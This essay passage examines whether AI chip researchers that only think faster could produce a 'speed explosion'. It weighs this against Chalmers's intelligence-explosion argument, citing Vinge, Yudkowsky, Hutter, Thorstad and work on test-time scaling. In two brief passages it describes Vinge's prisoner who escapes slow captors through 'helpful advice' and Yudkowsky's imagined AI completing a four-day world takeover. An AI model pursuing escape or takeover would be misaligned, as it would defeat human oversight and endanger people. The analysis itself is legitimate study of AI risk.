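None of the five premises compares the quality of one AI researcher's thinking with another's. Good's intelligence explosion depends on such comparisons at every step. Chalmers set out Good's reasoning formally, using three levels of machine intelligence:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
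- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

He argues that people will create AI within centuries, that AI+ will follow within decades, and that AI++ will follow within decades of that. The argument assumes that no disaster, shortage of resources or decision to stop prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to build better ones.

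### From AI+ to AI++

The last step comes from Good. The first AI+ is AI₁, its designer is AI₀, and δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between them. If each machine builds a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, a long enough series reaches AI++. Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times. If each machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, reaching that level takes 49 generations.

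Chalmers thinks each machine can build a successor that much better than itself because he assumes the proportionality thesis. If AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than AI₀, then the best machine AI₁ can design is also at least 10% more intelligent than the best one AI₀ can design. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for one kind of AI and one value of δ, for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

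He supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, with an average person. He suggests that a relatively small advantage in design ability allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. These are good objections, but they show only that the thesis lacks support, not that it is false.

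### Three ways the thesis could fail

Chalmers himself describes three ways in which the thesis might fail. Each looks different when the researchers gain only speed.

There may be a highest possible level of intelligence, though Chalmers would find it surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. A limit just above the human level would stop an intelligence explosion, but it would not affect researchers who stay at the human level and only think faster. Their speed would also have a limit, but engineers can at least estimate it.

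A 10% increase in intelligence might allow only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even infinitely many such gains would raise intelligence by only about 21% in total. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, but he thinks that a 10% gain would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%. With speed, returns can't diminish at the step from faster researchers to more research, because a researcher at twice the speed does twice as much research per year by definition, if the rest of the work keeps up (P4). They can still diminish later, when the research has to produce faster chips.

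Intelligence may correlate only weakly with design ability, so more intelligent systems need not be better designers. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes a similar objection from Walsh, who thinks the usual argument confuses the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. P2 avoids this problem by assuming that the AIs are already as good at chip research as the people who do it now, and running them faster doesn't change what they can design.

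### Measuring intelligence and measuring speed

The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers writes that almost any measure on which the argument succeeds can be rescaled into one on which it fails. Suppose four successive machines score 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each scores 100% higher than the one before. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, the same machines score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gains shrink from 100% to 50% and then 33%. Both scales put the machines in the same order. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to measures that roughly match people's intuitions about intelligence, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one machine is 10% or 20% more intelligent than another.

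Ord points out that chess ratings have this problem. They are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one beats the other. Deep Rybka 3's rating of 3,202 is 19% higher than Deep Blue's 2,700, but the gap of about 500 points corresponds to odds of roughly 18 to 1 in Deep Rybka 3's favor.

The choice of scale weakens some of Thorstad's evidence against an intelligence explosion. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvements. For chess and Go, the same improvements are exponential if measured by the odds of winning instead of by ratings. His other example is harder to dismiss. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would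 say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Speed has a natural scale, because "twice as fast" means doing the same work in half the time. Engineers often plot speed on a logarithmic scale, but this does not change the countdown, which is a sum of physical time.

The effect of speeding up a researcher is also simpler to work out than the effect of adding copies. *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post announcing a paper written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, led to a debate about copying a talented engineer called Ava. Its author argued that many copies of Ava would do more research roughly in proportion to their number, since they could retrain and come up with new ideas. A commenter replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would suffer from groupthink. If Ava instead runs twice as fast, she does in one year what would otherwise have taken her two.

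A fast team keeps its blind spots for a long subjective time, whereas the chip industry has hired new people throughout its history. But even with research getting harder at the historical rate, ten doublings would take a team of fixed size only about 43 subjective years, roughly one long career.

### P1 in place of the proportionality thesis

The speed explosion still needs a claim about returns, namely P1, that equal amounts of research bring equal percentage gains in computing speed. P1 is a proportionality claim about chips. It relates years of research to the speed of computers, and companies keep records of both. Chalmers's thesis instead relates intelligence to the ability to design intelligent systems, and nobody has an agreed measure of either.

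P1 is a strong claim because it implies that doubling speed from 512 to 1,024 takes no more research than doubling it from 1 to 2. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the equivalent assumption about intelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He supported it by citing Moore's law and software progress, which he said doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months with roughly constant effort. In an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad (2022) objected that hardware capacity is not intelligence, and that the effort had grown 18-fold. Only the second objection applies to the speed argument, which is about hardware.

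P1 could fail as badly as the proportionality thesis. If two subjective years of research doubled computing speed, the next two raised it by 50%, the next two by 25% and so on, speed would never reach five times its original level. The historical record suggests a much gentler decline. If each doubling is 15% harder than the last, successive two-year periods of research raise speed by about 91%, 78%, 67% and 60%. Each period also takes less physical time than the one before, so speed can still explode.

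### What speed alone cannot reach

The argument avoids the proportionality thesis, but it shows only that machines would become faster, not more intelligent in Chalmers's sense. He doesn't count extra speed as extra intelligence, so a machine with average human intelligence that runs a million times as fast is still AI, not AI+. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers concedes to Hutter that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. He suggests separating faster processing from better algorithms, then stipulating which of them counts as intelligence.

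He reasons the same way about brain emulation, the close simulation of a human brain on a computer. Beyond some point, simulating a brain more accurately doesn't make it more intelligent, so emulation alone is not clearly a path to AI+. But emulated brains on faster hardware might find another path much sooner than people would.

Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that doesn't mention intelligence, which makes it possible to test speed directly. It uses two capacities:

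- G is a self-amplifying capacity. Systems with more of it are at least proportionately better at creating systems with it.
- H is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science. A large enough increase in G always brings an increase in H.

In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability. He defines G′ as the highest level of G that a system can give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying if people can create systems with more G than they have, and if, from then on, doubling G at least doubles G′.

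Speed does not meet this definition if it is taken literally, because the definition sets no time limit, and with unlimited time a slow researcher can design anything that a fast one of the same quality can. Speed matters only if there is a deadline. The table shows the hardware speed that researchers could reach by two kinds of deadline if they stayed on their old computers while they worked. "Harder" means that research gets harder at the historical rate.

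| Researchers' speed | Two subjective years, P1 true | Two subjective years, harder | Two physical years, P1 true | Two physical years, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 8 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.6 | 64 | 23 |

Speed passes the test if every figure is at least double the one above it. If the deadline is in subjective time, speed only just passes when P1 is true, and it fails when research gets harder. If the deadline is in physical time, speed passes easily in both cases, because fast researchers do more work in the two years. It would then fail only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the last. The speed explosion is a claim about dates, so physical time is the better choice, and speed can serve as G.

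If H is the amount of research done per year, its connection with speed is immediate as long as P4 holds. But if H is the ability to solve problems that today's researchers could never solve however long they worked, no amount of speed is enough.

Chalmers also allows an indirect connection, in which G improves the ability to *create* systems with H. Fast researchers of ordinary quality might discover how to build more intelligent researchers. People can usually improve a program or a learning algorithm soon after they get it to work, which Chalmers gives as a reason to expect at least one such step. For speed alone to lead much further, intelligence would have to keep rising as the total amount of research grew. This assumption is like P1 with intelligence in place of computing speed, so it brings back the problem of measuring intelligence.

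In practice, the connection may not hold for every ability. Ord notes that much recent AI progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Performance on tasks without such a check might level off even with unlimited computing power. Computing speed could then explode while AIs remained worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

### Combining speed with intelligence

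In Chalmers's combined explosion, each machine is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the one before. The four-year limit comes from speed alone. The next table uses the same timetable and varies only the gains in intelligence.

| Gain in intelligence per generation | Total gain after seven generations (just under 4 years) | Total gain after infinitely many (4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 95% | unlimited |
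| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... | 29% | unlimited |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... | 21% | 21% |

In Ord's terms, doubling speed meets the Zeno condition on generation times but does not help meet the boundlessness condition on gains. Even gains that add up without limit can be useless in practice. With the gains in the middle row, intelligence would take more than 600 generations to double, and physics allows speed to double far fewer times than that.

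If the proportionality thesis is true, however, even a limited increase in speed saves decades. At human speed, the 49 generations to a hundredfold increase in intelligence would take 98 years. If speed doubled seven times and then stayed at 128 times human speed, they would take about 4.6 years. If six months of each generation's original two years were physical work that never got faster, the 49 generations would take about 28 years, which still counts as "soon after" by Chalmers's definition.

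Chalmers also uses speed in a more modest way. Nothing in Good's reasoning sets how long each step takes, so Chalmers adds the premise that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. The premise doesn't require the hardware to keep improving. At a constant 100 times human speed, 49 generations of two subjective years each would take about a year.

Fast hardware would make each generation arrive sooner, but it gives no reason to think that AI₁₀ can build a significantly better AI₁₁. If the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and keep halving, the first seven generations bring nearly all of the total 21% improvement. At 100 times human speed, the machines get there in about seven weeks instead of 14 years, but the gains after that are still negligible.

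As a fallback, Chalmers says that a limited gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together still have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In his 2012 reply, he goes further and suggests that growth in speed and numbers alone might come very close to AI++.

The reply adds little direct support for the thesis. Chalmers calls it "the key issue" and says that the success of his arguments may depend largely on it and on the structure of the space of possible intelligences. He is mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott does object that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answers that his definitions require every gain to be at least δ. This is correct, but it leaves open whether gains of that size can continue. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

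Chalmers also describes a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" could teach others to teach even better, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that a teacher who is 10% better produces pupils who teach 10% better. Anyone who defends the intelligence explosion has to explain why designing AI is different. Defenders of the speed explosion can at least point to decades of research that kept making computers faster.

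## What faster thinking can and cannot achieve

Seven doublings would make a researcher 128 times as fast as a human, enough to get through a 40-year career in under four months. If the researchers improve only in speed, the value of that speed depends on how much of science and engineering can be done just by spending more time on it.

### The dog at high speed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge gave the best-known reason to doubt how much speed alone can achieve. He imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. He called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than speed.

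Vinge still took weak superhumanity seriously. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, he argued, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally free them. Five years for the prisoner would be less than three minutes for the captors.

Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argued against the idea that silicon's speed advantage over the brain will by itself bring intelligence. A dog that thinks faster, he wrote, is still unlikely to play chess. He added that human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed may not replace. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about his own example of uploaded chip engineers in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he wrote that merely faster minds avoid "the really difficult and interesting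 part of the problem".

Yampolskiy replies in *The Singularity May Be Near* that nobody has tested whether a sped-up dog's brain could learn chess. He argues that a dog's brain is a neural network much like ours, so it might learn to play decent chess with thousands of years of training. He also points out that an Intel 286, a processor from the 1980s, is too slow to recognize live speech but could do it if it ran faster. The comparison is weak because the processor succeeds only if somebody has already written a speech recognition program for it, and nobody knows whether a dog's brain can learn the equivalent for chess.

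The speed explosion doesn't depend on the answer. P2 assumes AIs as good as the people who have kept computers improving for decades, whereas no dog has ever done research. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that brain emulation also undermines the dog argument, presumably because an emulated person would start with human abilities. Walsh's point about training loses its force too, because the AIs in P2 have already been trained.

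Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* argues that no discovery is as far beyond people as chess is beyond a dog. It cites the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of a critical level of complexity, above which machines can build others more complex than themselves. If intelligence has a similar threshold and people are above it, more intelligent minds would make discoveries sooner, but none that people could not eventually make. The essay adds that scientists can carry out the steps of any computer program by hand, so if people can write a program for a superior intelligence, enough people working fast enough could simulate it.

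Yudkowsky has a good counterexample. Some people never manage to understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never got bored, they could simulate von Neumann's brain with pencil and paper, but they still wouldn't understand linear algebra. The simulation would also be extremely slow. Hutter cites estimates of the brain's computing power that go up to 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that upper estimate, simulating one second of von Neumann's thought by hand, at one operation a second, would take about 317 million years, or 317 years for someone working at a million times human speed.

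In practice, fast researchers could probably reach what people would have reached with more time, but not much beyond it. That may still be a great deal. Yudkowsky remarks that human abilities seem sufficient to understand every future technology we can now imagine, although he considers this only weak evidence that greater abilities would not help.

### Discoveries that come one after another

Yudkowsky sees time as the main and obvious explanation for the difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first. He treats the suggestion that people had evolved to be more conscientious by the time of the Industrial Revolution as a small caveat. Time mattered because nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before the discovery of electricity. He calls this resource "serial causal depth", meaning the number of events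 that can happen one after another.

Computers can perform an enormous number of steps one after another. An ordinary processor from 2013 could perform about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. By comparison, if people had talked without a break for the past 150,000 years, with one remark every five seconds, the conversation would contain about 10¹² remarks. Neurons are so much slower than processors that anything a person does in one second involves at most about a hundred sequential steps.

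A Foresight Institute essay similarly argues that scientific knowledge has grown enormously without scientists becoming more intelligent. A person's IQ is fairly stable throughout life, and the average among scientists may even have fallen since Galileo's day because there are so many more of them. The essay concludes that AIs would follow the same path of discovery as people, with only the dates changed. This is Yudkowsky's research curve R(y), applied to all of human knowledge instead of computing speed.

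The table shows how long such a path would take if every part of the work sped up.

| Speed | A century of research | A thousand years of research |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 years | 125 years |
| 128 | 9 months | 7.8 years |
| 1,024 | 5 weeks | 1 year |

Most of this research would happen after the speed explosion, even if computers then stopped getting faster. Each generation in the countdown lasts two subjective years, so the researchers would have done only 14 years of work by the time they reached speed 128.

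How much of the thousand years fast researchers could compress depends on the field. Yudkowsky gives mathematics as the field where progress is limited almost entirely by the speed of thought. He asks whether mathematics has therefore advanced far beyond every other human achievement, or at about the same pace. If the pace has been about the same, slow thinking has probably held back the other sciences too. But fast researchers in other fields would soon have to wait for slow experiments, and past progress gives little idea of how far thought alone could go.

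Yudkowsky expects fast AI researchers to achieve a lot with the data people have already collected. He compares a fast AI to a whole civilization in a box with a slow internet connection, rather than a blind spirit trapped in a statue. The civilization's members would try to draw every possible conclusion from what they had and find the quickest way to build faster tools. He imagines an AI complaining that its four-day takeover of the world included a wait of twenty thousand subjective years for some proteins to arrive. Such an AI would have to think nearly two million times as fast as a human.

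### Speed superintelligence

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that can do everything a human can, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading guide to the book, describes two other forms. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do things that people in practice cannot do at all.

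According to Bostrom, the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, but each could eventually build the others and so indirectly achieve the same things. A speed superintelligence could do this by the route Chalmers allows, in which fast researchers of ordinary quality discover how to make better ones.

According to the guide, a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable group can. A person at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. The main exception is that a group can combine people with different knowledge and approaches, though a fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

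A commenter on the guide used four lists of important scientific and technical advances and found that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so the total number of advances hardly changed. He blames poor organization, since scientists can't keep up with most of what others publish. Other commenters think earlier scientists made the easier discoveries. One of them, a physicist who works on graphene (a form of carbon one atom thick), says that within a few years experiments went from attaching a few wires to a flake to assembling stacks of several materials.

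These explanations have different consequences for fast researchers. If scientists mostly wait for one another to read papers, hold meetings and change their minds, then speeding everyone up shortens the wait in proportion. If discoveries themselves get harder, researchers will achieve less in each subjective century than in the one before. The lists of advances fit both explanations, and they are a poor measure of progress because historians tend to choose a few highlights from every period, however much happened in it.

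### Speeding up the mind, its world, or both

Hutter asks what a speed-up would be like for the minds inside a computer, which he calls insiders, and for the people outside, who stay at human speed. The answer depends on whether the agent (anything that observes and acts) or its environment gets faster.

| What gets faster | What the agent notices | Effect on its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and environment equally | Nothing, unless it can see an outside clock | None |
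| Only the agent | Its world slows down | More thought, but less information for each hour of thought |
| Only the environment | Its world speeds up | More information, but less thought |

Hutter illustrates the last row with the example of slow colleagues. If they suddenly worked faster, you would get more done, and it would feel the same as if you had slowed down. You would also have more information for each decision, if you had time to take it in.

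The first row applies to a virtual world in which everything speeds up together. Its inhabitants would think, talk and see things happen at the same relative pace as before. If they could look out at the real world, it would appear to slow down, but the people in it would seem no less intelligent. If the inhabitants' computing speed went to infinity, they would experience an endless future within a finite physical time, and the outside world would seem to stop. Hutter compares this to the reverse of falling into a black hole, where the astronaut crosses the edge in a finite time but appears to a distant observer to take forever.

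Outsiders could follow events for a while by recording them and replaying them in slow motion. If the insiders ran at 1,000 times human speed, a recording of one day would take 2.7 years to watch. Later the insiders would be too fast to record, and outsiders could measure only general properties, such as how much heat the computers gave off. Even a complete record might look like random noise, because efficiently compressed data looks random.

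Hutter therefore asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened at all if neither side can observe it. This is less of a puzzle for the speed explosion, because people outside could still count the new chip designs that arrived each month, even if they understood none of the reasoning behind them.

Chip researchers would be in the situation of the second row much of the time, because their thinking would speed up more than their factories and experiments. Hutter expects extra thought to improve their decisions, but suspects there is a limit to what anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. For example, after 100 tosses of a coin, an estimate of how often it lands heads has a typical error of about five percentage points. A researcher needs 10,000 tosses to reduce that error to half a point, however long they spend analyzing the first 100.

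### Games with a perfect strategy

Some tasks also have a maximum level of skill. A player can quickly learn a perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe, and a player who then becomes a thousand times faster can play a thousand times as many games but can't play them any better. Hutter writes that a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe could have a speed explosion but no intelligence explosion.

Chess has a perfect strategy, which is to work through every possible continuation to the end of the game. No practical computer can do this, so programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Hutter thinks the real world is much richer than chess and may have no such limit. Even if it has one, he adds, a tiny advantage near that limit could decide who wins, as a fraction of a second does in many sports.

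Whether extra speed makes a chess program better depends on how the program uses it. Alan Turing wrote one of the first chess programs before any computer could run it, and worked out the moves by hand. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that each move took him 15 to 30 minutes and would take a computer from 2017 less than five milliseconds. But the program looks only two moves ahead, so, like Vinge's dog, it doesn't get better when it runs at least 180,000 times as fast.

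Some programs, called anytime algorithms, keep improving their answers for as long as they have time to search. In a timed game, a faster processor lets such a program find a better move, so its opponent can't tell whether it has become faster or more skilled. Hutter concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence, even though Chalmers can stipulate that they are different. He also warns that while some search and planning programs would eventually find the best answer, many learning programs stop improving before they reach it.

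Chess also gives an idea of how much speed it takes to make up for weaker judgment. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second when it played Kasparov, who by Yudkowsky's account examined about two, yet they were closely matched. Kasparov's better sense of which moves to consider therefore made up for Deep Blue's speed advantage of about 100 million times, which is far more than the speed explosion could plausibly provide.

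### Longer thinking in language models

Today's reasoning models work somewhat like anytime algorithms. They write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so a model that runs twice as fast can write a chain twice as long by the same deadline.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of longer thinking in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They trained a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. When the model was about to stop thinking, they could suppress the stop signal and add the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30. The improvement flattened after about six extensions, and suppressing the stop signal too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

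They also tested parallel attempts by having the original model, without the extra training, answer each question up to 64 times and taking the most common answer. This never matched the performance of the retrained model when it thought for longer. The result favors sequential thinking, but the retrained model had also learned to reason better, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of thinking longer.

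The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that its R1-Zero model learned to write much longer chains of reasoning during training by trial and error, and that its average score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Taking a majority vote over 64 parallel attempts by the model raised the score to 86.7%. Voting works well when the answer is a single number, but there is no obvious way to vote on 64 different chip designs.

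The choice between one long attempt and many short ones matters less for the speed explosion than it seems, because a faster model can do either. A model that runs 64 times as fast can make 64 attempts one after another in the time that one used to take, or use some of that time to build on its earlier attempts. Slow copies working in parallel can also make 64 attempts in that time, but they can't build on earlier ones.

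Thinking for longer can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) constructed tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. Some were easy counting questions with irrelevant details added, and the longer Claude models reasoned, the more these details distracted them. A fast researcher can avoid this problem by stopping early and moving on to the next question. But the result is a reason not to assume that a thousand years of thought by today's models would be worth as much as a thousand years of human science. Competition questions can't show whether it would be either, because they take people only minutes or hours.

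### Exponential computing and linear gains

Thorstad argues against an intelligence explosion by citing a survey in which Thompson and colleagues measured the benefits of extra computing power over much longer periods. In all five fields they studied, performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power.

The last column of the table extends their results to a 128-fold increase, or seven doublings.

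| Task | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain from a 128-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 510 points |
| Go | 246 rating points | 518 points |
| Three-day temperature forecast | error smaller by 0.33°F | 0.7°F |
| Protein folding, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 14 points |
| Successful exploratory wells, BP | 43 percentage points | 91 percentage points |

The protein-folding figures come from only five models. The oil figures come from one company and leave out drilling's tendency to get harder over time. Such trends must also end somewhere. The last figure in the oil row is a gain of 91 percentage points, which is impossible for a company that already strikes oil in more than 9% of its wells.

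These results apply to speed as well as to the total amount of computing. Running a chess program on a machine ten times as fast is equivalent to giving it ten times as long for each move. US government forecasters use the same equivalence when they plan for new computers. To test whether twice the computing power would improve a forecast that takes an hour to compute, they can let the calculation run for two hours on the old machine.

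Chess illustrates why the gains are slow. If a player has 10 possible moves at each turn, looking four turns ahead means considering 10,000 sequences, and looking six turns ahead means considering a million. A program 100 times as fast can therefore search only two turns further. Weather models have a milder form of the problem, since doubling their resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. Walsh adds that some problems grow too quickly for any exponential improvement to keep up, and that others cannot be solved by any program, however fast.

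Thorstad concludes from these results that an intelligence explosion would need hardware to improve faster than exponentially. He anticipates the objection that chess ratings and forecast errors are imperfect measures of intelligence, and invites his opponents to name a measure that shows consistent exponential growth.

Linear gains can still matter a great deal, which is a better reply than pointing to possible nonlinear gains, such as in the odds of winning at chess. Linear gains took chess programs from novice level in 1957 to well beyond any human champion. Between 1972 and 2017, the average error of three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that weather forecasts are worth $31.5 billion a year to the US economy, and find that computing power explains between 73% and 94% of the variation in forecast accuracy.

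Thorstad's argument is a serious objection to the idea that faster hardware alone will produce superintelligence, but a much weaker objection to the speed explosion. The speed explosion requires a chip researcher who thinks twice as fast to produce designs of the same quality in half the time, not designs that are twice as good.

The gains would also arrive sooner. In chess, each doubling of computing power is worth about 73 rating points. If computing power doubles every two years, a program takes 14 years to gain 510 points. In the standard countdown it would gain them in just under four years, and the last 73 points would take about 11 days.
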